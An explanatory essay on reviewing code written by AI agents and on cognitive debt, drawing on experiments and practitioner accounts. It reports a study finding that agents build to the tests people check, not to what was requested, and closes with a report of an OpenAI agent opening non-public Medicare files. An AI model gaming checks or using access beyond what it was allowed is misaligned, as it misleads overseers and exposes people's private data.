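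**A limit on submissions** addresses the cause. If agents stop taking new tasks whenever 18 requests are waiting, reviewers can give each one 20 minutes and nothing waits much longer than a day. Someone then has to choose the 18 most useful tasks, which no one had to do when code took so little effort to produce. The limit leaves agents idle, and if a company counts merged requests, that count will fall by more than half. The limit also tempts people to put more into each request, so a limit on lines of code waiting for review would be harder to get around.

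I expect most teams to need review by risk first, because the other measures work better once teams know which changes matter. A limit is most useful for high-risk changes, where it prevents a busy week from shortening a 30-minute review to 10 minutes.

### Can tests and automated reviewers replace reading?

Some developers would rather stop reading code line by line, and they have some good arguments. Human reviewers miss a great deal, as the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. Once written, a test can be rerun on every later change with almost no effort. Programmers already trust compilers to translate their code for the machine, and don't read the result. And if most human approvals come without comment anyway, good tests and an AI reviewer may well be stricter than the people they replace.

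Practitioners quoted by Ververs and colleagues give some support to this. One, whose project has 1,500 tests, reports that Claude Code is good at running the relevant ones as it works and all of them at the end. Steinberger advises asking the model for tests after every feature or fix, because this will probably uncover a bug. He adds that AI is generally bad at writing good tests, but that people rarely write one for every fix either. Ronacher also finds agents poor at writing tests, though great at setting up the software that runs them.

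The comparison with compilers fails because instructions to an agent lack the exact rules of a programming language. Suppose a programmer asks for code that locks an account after five failed logins. She means five in a row, but the agent takes it to mean five in total and writes the code that way. It also writes a test that enters five wrong passwords and expects a lock. The test passes, but customers who mistype their password twice a year are locked out in the third year.

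A test consists of an input and an expected result. An agent that misunderstands what the code should do can write the wrong expected result, and adding more agents may not prevent this. *Nexus* (2025), which proposes a system for generating expected results, criticises an earlier system in which several agents discussed what the results should be. Those agents all worked from the same description of the code, with nearly identical instructions, so they shared one interpretation of it. An AI reviewer that reads the same sentence as the agent that wrote the login code could misread it in the same way and approve both the code and the test.

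The case for skipping the reading is therefore strongest when the expected results come from somewhere else, for example when an agent rewrites a program that already works. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to rebuild a working table component in a different programming framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. A set of 222 tests compared its behaviour with the original's, and the agents could see the names of the tests they failed but not the tests' code. All of the tests ran on a demonstration program, so the researchers inspected the library separately. *Building to the Test* concludes that agents deliver what people check, not what they requested. Passing accurate tests that the agent can't edit therefore doesn't show that the work meets requirements the tests don't measure.

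Most work has no original to compare with, so a person has to supply some of the expected results. For the account lock, the programmer could write a test before the run to check that the account stays open after four failed logins, a successful one and another failure. That takes a minute, and the agent can't misread the test as easily as her sentence. If she also denies the agent permission to edit the test, she can use her nine minutes of review to look for cases that neither of them has tested.

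## How people lose understanding of a system that agents build

A reviewer who looks only for mistakes can approve a correct change without learning how it works. Because the program still runs correctly for customers, she doesn't notice the gap in her understanding until she has to change that part of the program or tell an agent how to. By then, she may not understand dozens of earlier changes.

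### A program as a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is more than its source code. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, summarized his argument in a February 2026 blog post. She described a program as a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it.

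People who hold such a theory can explain the program, justify it and change it. Suppose the programmer in the login example had written the login code herself. She could explain that accounts lock after five wrong passwords because thieves once broke into several accounts by guessing. She could justify the number five because she first tried three and customers complained. If the shop wanted to let customers log in with a phone number, she would know to change the password-reset page too, because it uses the same counter of wrong passwords.

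Anyone who reads the code can find the number five, but the complaints aren't recorded there. A newcomer who lowers the limit to three to make the shop safer will repeat her mistake.

In a large program, no one holds the whole theory. Each developer knows some parts and, ideally, knows whom to ask about the rest.

### Cognitive, technical and intent debt

A week after her first post, Storey defined cognitive debt as the gap that accumulates when a system changes faster than a team's shared understanding of how it works, why it works that way and how they can change it. Researchers had already applied the term in 2025 to essay writers who relied on ChatGPT, and in October of that year Willison (2025) posted a passage about the cognitive debt of coding with language models.

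Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for whole projects. In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), she said that individuals don't have cognitive debt of their own. A team can manage well when most members don't know the payment code, as long as someone does and the others know who.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt and intent debt. Technical debt is what shortcuts in the code leave behind. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult. The last column applies these distinctions to the web shop.

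| Debt | Where the problem lies | What becomes harder | Example in the login code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Changing the system | Two functions check passwords, so every change has to go into both |
| Cognitive | In the team's shared understanding | Predicting what a change will do | Nobody knows that there are two functions |
| Intent | In missing or outdated records | Judging whether the system still does what it should | Nobody wrote down why accounts lock after five attempts |

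A team can have one of these debts without the others. Its code may be clean and well tested even though nobody can explain it, or messy but thoroughly understood by its only author. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because agents can tidy code and write tests, but expects the other two debts to grow.

Missing written reasons, poor understanding and messy code can also make each other worse. Without written reasons, newcomers form a wrong picture of the system and make poor design decisions. Those decisions leave messy code, which makes the system harder to understand. People who don't know the reasons also can't write them down for the next newcomer. Developers may never recover a reason that everyone has forgotten, though they can tidy messy code years later.

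### How the gap grows from one change to the next

People who accept an agent's code can miss what they would have learned by writing it themselves. Storey connects this habit with cognitive surrender, but it can also be a sensible choice. For example, her students wanted quick feedback on their product ideas, and she thinks they were right to want it.

In the web shop, the gap might grow over three agent runs. To fix a bug that logs customers out too early, an agent stores a second copy of the time of their last visit. The programmer reads the summary and merges the change. In the next run, an agent adds a "remember me" button that relies on the second copy. In the third, an agent changes the password-reset page, which clears only the first copy. Now anyone who has stolen a customer's password and ticked "remember me" stays logged in after the customer resets the password. To find the cause,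 the programmer needs to know one fact about each of the three changes, none of which she learned at the time.

A simple calculation shows why such trouble can seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose a team understands all of its system at first. Each week, agents replace 5% of the code, and someone on the team comes to understand 30% of the replacement. After t weeks, the share of the system that someone understands is

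0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95ᵗ

Many changes affect several parts of a program at once. If a change affects three parts, the chance that someone understands all three is roughly the cube of the share of the program they understand.

| Week | Share of the system someone understands | Chance that someone understands all three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 37% |
| 26 | 48% | 11% |
| 52 | 35% | 4% |

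After half a year, the team's understanding of the code has fallen by about half, and the team fully understands only one in nine of these larger changes. If agents replaced code twice as fast, this would take about half as long. The level where the decline ends depends only on how much of the new code people come to understand, not on the pace. If they came to understand 90% of it, which may be closer to a team that writes its own code, the team's understanding would level off at 90% of the code and 73% of the larger changes.

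These numbers are invented, and the cube exaggerates the problem because developers mostly work on parts they know. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out developers who forget what they knew or quit.

Passing tests reveal none of this. The signs that Storey lists appear in people's behaviour instead:

- developers hesitate to make changes because they fear side effects;
- a change has results that its author didn't expect;
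- newcomers take a long time to become useful, even with documentation;
- only one or two people can answer questions about the system;
- team members lose track of who knows what.

Each sign can have another cause. Developers may hesitate because the tests are poor, for example, and onboarding was slow in many companies before AI. Storey also mentions a sign of intent debt that increases spending: agents use more time and tokens than expected because they lack the background they need.

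### Three accounts from practice

Storey's main example is a course on entrepreneurship in which she had encouraged students to use AI. They quickly put products in front of users, but then struggled to act on the feedback. By week 7 or 8, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. They hadn't written any of it down either.

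She also told LeadDev about a team in which one member supervised the AI while the others knew little about the code. Even that member couldn't make a requested change and said, "Every time I try to change something, something else breaks."

Messy code can also break in unexpected places, and Storey grants that the students' code might have been messy. To separate the two explanations, someone could give an outsider the code and a good account of its design. If every change the outsider made also broke something, the code would be the more likely cause. Storey doesn't report such a test, and student projects also got stuck before AI. Her diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on conversations with the team.

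Willison (2026) reports that he experimented with generating entire features from prompts without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he no longer had a firm idea of what his projects could do or how they worked. Each new feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he couldn't decide with confidence what to do next.

Willison is an experienced programmer, so inexperience doesn't explain his difficulty. The students couldn't make a change without breaking something, whereas Willison's features worked but he no longer knew which new ones to ask for. A better agent would probably have helped the students more than it would have helped him.

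Mario Zechner, who created Pi, the agent framework that OpenClaw uses, argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026) that agents' small mistakes pile up because nothing limits how fast agents make them. A person can add only so many mistakes to a program in a day, and usually cleans up the code when it becomes too painful to work with. A group of agents can add thousands of lines in hours, and agents don't learn from an error unless someone notices it and writes an instruction against it.

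Each agent also sees only part of the program and none of the other agents' decisions, so it writes functions that already exist elsewhere. As the program grows, an agent's searches find a smaller share of the relevant code, so agents can't clean up the mess either. Zechner believes two people with agents can create as much complexity within weeks as a large company does in years.

The owners discover the problem when they want a feature that the structure can't support, or when a release deletes customers' data. At that point, Zechner writes, they can't trust the code or their many tests, because agents wrote both, and they can only try out the product by hand. Good tests would let a team work safely on code it doesn't fully understand, so the lack of understanding matters much more when the team can't trust its tests.

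Zechner is warning his readers about this, not describing his own projects. He calls his evidence anecdotal, and some of it comes from people at other companies. He wrote in March 2026, and newer models may search large programs better. His advice to generate only as much code as people can review applies however well models search, although following it means giving up more potential output as models get faster.

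### An experiment with a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has just written for them. They recruited computer science students at two American colleges and analysed data from 54. The recruits averaged about five years of programming experience and 16 months of programming with AI.

The students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player placed two symbols per turn and won by filling a row or column. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files directly and summarised what it had done. They could accept or reject its edits. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only syntax help and snippets of a few lines, so they wrote most of the program themselves. Both tools used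 GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then took a surprise test of up to 12 questions about their own code, and could see only the pieces of it included in some questions. In the table, the effect size is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between students. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

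| Question | With agent | With chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The gap is widest for recognising one's own code, where the students with the agent did only slightly better than a coin toss. But maintaining a program hardly requires this skill, and people naturally remember what they typed. It is more worrying that over a third of the agent group's answers about the purpose of their code were wrong.

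The groups didn't differ on the last question, which comes closest to what Naur thought a theory was good for. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the students with the agent understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. If the second explanation is right, there are at least two kinds of understanding, and agents harm people's understanding of the code much more than their understanding of how it behaves.

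In the last part, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own program with only the chatbot to help. They had to let players win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The students who had used the agent began with better programs but did little better than the others at extending them.

Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on this result. They estimated that the better starting program raised performance on the second task by about 18 percentage points, and that poorer understanding lowered it by about 20. With a small direct effect included, the estimated overall effect of having used the agent was a gain of 4 points, with a 95% interval from −16 to +24. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a real advantage for either group. The estimated effect of poor understanding is also uncertain, because the researchers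 assigned the tools at random but couldn't assign understanding, and students who understood more may also have been more motivated.

With the chatbot, students who had done well on a quiz about web programming built better programs. With the agent, novices built programs as good as experts' but understood their own less well, so a manager who saw only the finished websites couldn't have told who would be able to explain one.

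Reading the agent's edits may have helped. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. These groups are tiny, and the first group also knew more to begin with. It still scored below the students with the chatbot, who averaged about 84% across the four kinds of question.

Both groups had some AI help, so the study doesn't compare AI with no AI. The chatbot was also much more restricted than the ones people normally use, so the gap may reflect the benefit of having to write code as much as any harm from agents. The students were all new to a small program that they would never need again, so they had little reason to study it.

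### An experiment with planted errors

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, university staff and professional developers three small Java programming tasks: removing a line break from a text, calculating grades and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and compared each participant across the three conditions.

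A solution counted as finished once it passed tests that the participants couldn't see. The experimenter then planted four errors in each participant's two solutions, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. For the third task, participants received a ready-made solution with five errors. They had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI chat | Never seen before |
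|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The estimates in the last row adjust for differences in skill and task order. Participants needed about 22% less time per error in handwritten code than in code from the chat, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be very small. The gap between chat code and unseen code is larger and much more certain, so prompting, judging and adapting an AI's code apparently teaches people something about it.

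Whether the chat was worth using depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Programming took 14.5 minutes on average with the chat and almost 25 without it, though people who used the chat then spent about 30 seconds longer searching for errors. They also overlooked 20% of the errors in code from the chat, compared with 11.5% in their own. The time saved is probably worth the extra missed errors in a grade calculator, but it may not be in code that handles payments.

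Memory may explain much of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chat code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that memory is part of what a developer needs. That is fair, but the test took place in the same session, and after six months the handwritten code might have lost much of its advantage as memory faded.

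The chat was also weaker than current agents. It used Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off, and it failed the grade task on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials. Participants therefore had to look for mistakes, which probably taught them something. Those who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated lines later took longer to find errors. More people might copy and keep text this way if the model succeeded on the first attempt, although Oertel and colleagues note that a better model's code might also be easier to follow because it is closer to what developers expect.

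Neither experiment tested an unattended run. The closest condition is perhaps the unseen code, because those participants knew what the program should do but had not helped write it. They took 2.7 times as long per error as they did with their own code. A programmer who sets a goal, goes to lunch and merges the result because the tests pass is in much the same position, and would do better if she read the pull request closely first.

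Participants didn't use the time they saved to check the chat's code more thoroughly. They ran the program and its tests about as often in both conditions. One participant said that the tests had passed and that the rest was "a problem for my future self".

### Do people notice what they don't understand?

Storey calls cognitive debt invisible, partly because people who rely on AI can feel more certain than they should, as Shaw and Nave found with their puzzles. In the two programming experiments, however, people's ratings of their own understanding went with their performance. Balepur and colleagues found that students who rated their understanding lower also scored lower. Oertel and colleagues found that higher ratings went with faster searches. In their experiment, 12 of 33 people said they understood their handwritten solution better, 3 said they understood the chat solution better, and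 18 saw no difference.

People may thus have a fair idea of how well they understand code they have just finished, but that awareness doesn't necessarily change what they do. Students who had worked only with the chatbot still rated the agent higher as a tool for new tasks, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. One asked why anyone should learn all this if the AI can do the building.

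Storey's claim could still be true of teams. A developer may know that she merged something she only half understood, but her colleagues don't know this and may assume she can explain it. No one collects these doubts across the team, and within a few months she may have forgotten which changes they were about.

### What happens over months

Storey's definition concerns a team over the life of a project, while both experiments measured individuals within a single session. The experiments support the first step of her argument, that people learn less about a piece of code when AI writes more of it, but they can't show how these small losses add up. Teams might relearn what they need whenever something breaks, which would keep the total loss modest. The total might also grow faster than the individual losses, as in the calculation with three parts.

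It isn't clear whether working with AI reduces people's understanding of a program. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between work with and without AI, although participants who let the AI lead struggled later. In another experiment, 15 people worked on an existing program, and an AI assistant made them faster without improving their understanding of it. Experiments this small can easily miss a moderate effect.

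Most of the evidence about longer periods comes from practitioners' accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviews 76 practitioner sources, which report harm to maintenance, developers' expertise and teams' shared knowledge. It calls for research on how cognitive debt builds up over time and for tested measures of understanding. Practitioners who have had trouble are more likely to write about it, so these sources can show what goes wrong but not how often.

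The software company Infobip has followed its interns since 2022, and LeadDev reports that those who trained after AI tools became common said they had improved less. However, the survey asked about their skills, not how well they understood a particular system.

### Did anyone understand the code before?

Many programmers answer that none of this is new. People in large companies have always been responsible for code that others wrote, often colleagues who left long ago. They may not remember why they wrote some of their own code six months earlier. Some programmers add that they would rather have an agent's code than a stranger's, because the agent at least answers questions and acts on criticism.

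Storey accepts much of this. She says that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system, and that developers have long copied solutions they didn't fully grasp. She considers the speed at which the gap can grow, and the difficulty of detecting it, to be new. She replies to those who blame poor discipline that clear specifications and careful reviews would help in principle, but that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back.

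In some respects, code written by an agent is no harder to work with than code inherited from a former employee. People can read, run and write tests for both, and the former employee usually can't be reached to answer questions. An agent may even be more helpful than the employee would be, since it can read thousands of lines within minutes and describe what they do.

A person who programmed a login page to lock after five failed attempts might remember the customer complaints behind that choice. If an agent wrote the lock, another agent asked about it a year later has no memory of that run and has to infer the reason from the code and whatever records exist. It may answer correctly if the records include the original instruction. Otherwise, its answer may be a plausible guess, and the first agent may have chosen five only because many programs use that number.

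A careful maintainer who inherits code written by people leaves odd rules alone, because someone probably had a reason for them. In code written by agents, an odd rule could be an accident, or it could be a legal requirement that someone typed into a prompt and never saved. If the maintainer keeps every such rule, accidental ones build up in the program, but if she deletes them, she will eventually delete a requirement.

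When people write a program, somebody understands each part at first, and that knowledge declines as they forget or leave. If agents write the program and people only skim the results, people may lack that understanding from the start. Even a new product is then like code inherited from another team, with nobody available to explain it.

Judging roughly by the unseen code in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, "no worse than inherited code" could still mean that people take more than twice as long to find an error and overlook a third of them. A company whose system is mostly old code by former employees has less to lose, because it already works under these conditions. The loss is greatest for a small team that builds its own product, which was the position of both Storey's students and Willison.

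A manager at the web shop who has never seen the login code relies on a programmer who can explain it. If agents wrote the code and the programmer read only the summaries, nobody at the shop can explain it. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that developers no longer need to understand the code at all because managers have always trusted their staff without reading their work.

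## Ways to keep understanding a system that agents change

The web shop's manager can leave the details of the login code to the programmer, but the programmer has to decide how much of that code she needs to understand herself. If she studied every line that agents write, she would lose much of the time they save her.

### How much understanding is enough?

Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, argues in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026) that people should understand a system well enough to take part in the next decision. A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and a person's ideas for the next round depend on what they know about the system. For example, a programmer who doesn't know that a shop's system stores old orders won't think of adding a button that repeats one. Litt thinks many people value understanding for a slightly wrong reason,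 which is to check the agent's work. That reason should matter less over time because agents keep getting better at checking their own work.

Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, objects that the word "debt" makes a choice that is sometimes sensible sound like a failure. Families take out mortgages to buy a house decades sooner, and startups knowingly write messy code to learn sooner whether customers want the product. People in finance call this leverage, and it can increase losses as well as gains. He adds that programming has always progressed by letting people forget details, as when someone writes an app in Python without thinking about the processor. He therefore asks only that people understand the right layer, at the right time and in enough detail for the decision they face.

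Litt could probably accept that standard. The two differ more over how much it matters when people know less. But a family with a mortgage knows what it owes. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that teams usually take on technical debt deliberately and know roughly where it is, but build up comprehension debt without deciding to, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the tests passed. Haldar's argument therefore works best for a team that chooses in advance which code it won't try to understand.

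Willison (2026) decides how closely to read code by how predictable it is. If a feature only fetches data and outputs it in a standard format, he tries it out, guesses how it works and glances at the code to be sure, but he wants to understand the core of an application. Volkov (2026), in *The Z/L Continuum*, also bases how closely people read on the task, and would shift supervision towards monitoring the running system and undoing bad changes. This works better for a badly placed button than for a payment error, which may cost customers money before anyone can undo it.

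### The comparison with compilers

Haldar thinks programmers can already treat agent-written code for some kinds of app like a compiler's output, keeping the written specification and regenerating the code when they need it. He concedes that in most cases people still have to catch the agent's mistakes.

Even a flawless agent would still have to make choices that a compiler doesn't, because its instructions lack the exact rules of a programming language, as with the account lock. Two compilers may translate `total = price + shipping` into different machine code, but both programs will calculate the same total. An agent told to "retry failed payments" must choose which failures count, how often to try again and how long to wait, and the next decision about payments may depend on those choices. Osmani notes that two engineers who build the same specification will produce systems that behave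 differently in many ways, without either being wrong.

More detailed instructions leave an agent fewer choices, but Osmani argues that a specification that settled everything would be more or less the program itself. People also discover many requirements only while building. Somebody usually finds a compiler's faults because millions of programs pass through it, whereas an agent's retry rule may exist in only one company's code.

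Agents are more like a manager's staff, who also fill in what their instructions leave open. But an employee can usually explain a choice the next day, while an agent's reasons are lost when its session ends unless somebody saved them, as one practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* points out.

### The morning after a retry rule

Suppose the web shop's payment service sends each charge to an outside provider. Sometimes the provider doesn't reply, and the customer's order fails. Overnight, an agent adds a rule that resends those charges once, and all the tests pass.

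A missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed. The provider may have taken the money before the connection broke, in which case a second request could charge the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by attaching a unique key to each order, if the provider ignores a second charge with the same key. Before the programmer merges the change, she should be able to answer these questions:

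| Question | What the record should contain | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did we need this? | Last month, 1 in 200 charges got no reply | "It makes payments more reliable" |
| Which failures does it retry? | Only missing replies, never declined cards | "Errors, I think" |
| What prevents a double charge? | Both attempts use the same order key | "The tests passed" |
| Why only two attempts? | Two attempts of 6 seconds and a 1-second pause take 13 seconds, and the checkout page waits only 15 | "Two is a common choice" |
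| What if both attempts fail? | The shop holds the order and asks the provider whether it took the money | "The customer can pay again" |
| How do we turn it off? | The name of the setting and who may change it | "I'd ask an agent" |

The worrying answers may be true. Two attempts may well be a common choice, but someone who knows only that can't tell whether three would be safe. If a colleague asks an agent for a third attempt a month later, the change would still pass tests of the payment service alone. But three attempts and two pauses take 20 seconds, so the checkout page shows an error while the payment service is still trying. When the customer presses "pay" again, this creates a new order with a new key, and the shop may charge them twice.

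### Does an explanation restore understanding?

Researchers have tested explanations, quizzes and writing code by hand in experiments. Most other practices rest on practitioners' reports.

Litt has an agent write an explanation of each change. It starts with background on the existing system, then gives the idea behind the change, then goes through the code in a sensible order with commentary. He reads the explanation before the code, sometimes on paper. For the retry rule, the explanation might start with how a charge travels from the checkout page to the provider.

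The evidence that explanations help is mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of programmers saw short explanations attached to code that an AI had just generated, while another had a chatbot in their editor. The first group answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for the second. Both groups could get explanations, so the result mainly supports putting them next to the code.

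Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no such benefit. They showed 86 Python programmers small functions, each with an AI-written check that was supposed to hold whenever the function worked properly. The programmers judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Adding a comment that explained the check made no overall difference.

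Three of the four kinds of comment were deliberately inaccurate, so this was a hard test for explanations. But the inaccurate comments also raised programmers' confidence, from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25, and programmers judged less accurately with them than with accurate ones. A poor explanation can therefore make people feel they understand while worsening their judgment. The comments came from older models, and newer ones probably write better explanations. Still, *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code, and they can't reliably explain code they don't understand.

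A reader may not retain even a good explanation. Litt easily believes he has understood something he has only read, so his explanations end with a five-question quiz. He doesn't send code to colleagues until he passes, and he does the same when he reviews theirs. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it keeps work with the agent from moving faster than his understanding.

### Having to explain the code

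Education research supports this. According to *ExplainRoute* (2026), studies consistently find that learners come to understand something by explaining it themselves, and that reading a correct explanation isn't enough.

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested requiring people to explain AI-written code before they could use it. Seventy-eight novices had up to 90 minutes to build an app for choosing courses. One group worked without AI and another used it freely. For the third group, the software blocked the AI's code until a second AI model accepted the participant's explanation of how it worked. This took 2.4 attempts on average, and explanations were usually rejected because they merely restated the code.

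The experimenter then removed everyone's access to the AI and added a bug that made chosen courses disappear when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the finished app | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

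Explaining the code added about 16 minutes and raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points. If such a fault were certain to occur once, explaining the code would save time on average as long as each failed repair wasted more than about 43 minutes.

The experiment probably overstates what an ordinary quiz can do. The software asked participants how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the app keeps track of), and the planted fault was in that part of the code. Someone writing a quiz on the retry rule can't know whether next month's problem will involve that rule. The participants were also novices who made the repair in the same session, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing them down may have helped by itself. Most of the people who had to explain the code initially found it annoying, so a team in a hurry might switch the requirement off.

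The kind of question may matter too. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 82 students either read an AI's code with an explanation or work with the code in one of seven more active ways. On a later test without AI, the readers averaged 31.5 points. Students who had to work out each step before seeing its code averaged 58.3, but they took 15 minutes per session instead of 10. With only about ten students per method, the difference could be due to chance. Some students who answered questions about finished code complained that the questions covered small parts of the code and never the whole.

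A second study, with 42 students, is more directly relevant to whether people understand or only feel that they do. Students judged their own ability more accurately after working out the steps themselves than after reading an explanation. Neither study tested professional developers or a large system.

For the retry rule, "What would happen if we allowed three attempts?" is therefore a better question than "How many attempts do we allow?" The programmer should also write some questions herself, because if the agent overlooked the checkout page, the agent will probably leave it out of both its explanation and its quiz, and she could pass without learning about the connection.

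### Writing some parts by hand

Oertel and colleagues showed that people found more planted errors in code they had written themselves than in code from an AI chat. That supports writing important parts by hand, but not everything. Zechner recommends writing the architecture and the interfaces between parts by hand. Willison agrees that people need to slow down, but he is not convinced that writing code by hand is the best remedy.

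It takes less effort for a person to define what each function takes in and returns and let the AI fill in the rest, an approach one practitioner describes in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*. In the payment service, the programmer could write the few lines that decide whether to retry a charge and leave the logging to the agent.

Other practitioners suggest retyping the agent's code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested something similar by having students type over each line while reading what it did. This took 17 minutes, and some students found it tedious. The method also wasn't among those that led to the highest scores afterwards, perhaps because copying requires no decisions.

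Interactive tools can give people some of the experience of doing the work without having to write the code. An agent wrote a script to move Litt's website to a new framework, but he couldn't judge the script. So he had the agent build a control panel that let him carry out the move step by step and watch the old and new sites side by side. He felt he understood the result about as well as if he had done the move by hand.

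*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a live map that shows a project's parts and marks what the agent changes. Such a map might show, for example, that a checkout page depends on a payment service. In a very small study, eight developers used the map and eight used only a chat. Both groups scored about the same on the main comprehension measure, but the map group better understood the relationships between parts. They also reported higher mental demand and trusted the agent less.

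### What practitioners recommend

Osmani advises stating what a change should do before anyone writes it. For the retry rule, three sentences would be enough: retry only when no reply arrives, never charge an order twice, and finish before the checkout page stops waiting. This takes a few minutes and makes the programmer think about the checkout page while the choice is still open. Willison passes on a related trick of having the model write a technical plan for itself and a readable essay for the person. Neither method shows what the agent decided later, so the programmer should also ask for a list of the choices her instructions left open.

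Someone has to save the reasons for each change alongside the code. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) proposes that a commit should contain more than code, so that developers can recover their understanding later. Practitioners recommend recording the problem, the reason for the approach, the alternatives and the known exceptions. Such records go out of date, and an agent can easily add a convincing reason afterwards. Marking which reasons came from a person and which the agent inferred would help.

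People may not read the records a team keeps, so some teams want a named person who can explain each module. One practitioner suggests checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often and was largely written by AI. If one engineer leaves, the other can still explain the file. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* warns against using the results to rate individuals, since people would then hide what they don't know.

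The technology consultancy Thoughtworks relies more on automation. In April 2026, its Technology Radar, a regular guide to software trends, placed the problem under "Caution" in the entry *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026). The entry recommends automatic feedback for agents, tracking the team's mental load, and "architectural fitness functions", which are automated checks that a system still follows its design rules. In the web shop, such a check could fail whenever all the payment attempts together take longer than the checkout page waits. It would have blocked the third attempt even if everyone had forgotten the reason for the rule, but someone would first have had to understand the rule well enough to write the check. The entry presents no measurements and is no longer in the current edition, though Thoughtworks says that recent entries are likely to remain relevant.

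The last option is to pause the agents until people catch up, in line with Zechner's advice to generate only as much code as people can review. Fatigue is another reason to pause. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, tired developers are tempted to accept code that works and passes its tests without considering how it fits into the overall plan.

Pausing an agent helps only if people use the time to study the code, and the pauses may need to be long. If an agent writes 1,000 lines a night and the programmer can study 250 lines a day, the agent can work only one night in four. But if only 200 of those lines affect payments, logins or other parts she has decided to understand, she can study them the next day and the agent can run every night. The shop would still have code that nobody understands, but only in the parts it chose to leave unstudied.

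## Noticing a failure and taking over from the agent

Eventually, something breaks in a part of the shop that nobody has studied, and a person has to take over. She must notice the failure, work out what state the system is in, and have the skill to repair it.

Suppose an agent adds the third payment attempt on a Friday evening, and the shop begins to double-charge ten customers an hour. The programmer learns about it from complaints on Monday morning, 60 hours later. She takes 3 hours to find the connection with the checkout page and 1 hour to fix the fault. The table shows how much several improvements would help.

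| | Double charges |
|---|---|
| Complaints after 60 hours, then a 4-hour repair | 640 |
| The same, but she repairs it in 2 hours | 620 |
| The same, but she switches retries off immediately | 600 |
| An alarm after 2 hours, then a 4-hour repair | 60 |
| An alarm after 2 hours, and she switches retries off immediately | 20 |

If the fault goes unnoticed for a whole weekend, her skill hardly affects the damage. With a good alarm, her skill matters more, because a repair that is 2 hours faster prevents a third of the remaining double charges. It matters even more if she has to understand the fault before she can tell what to switch off.

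### Failures that people found weeks later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew about it and when, using emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

| Date | What people knew | Days since the incident |
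|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody notices | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, where nobody sees the message | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
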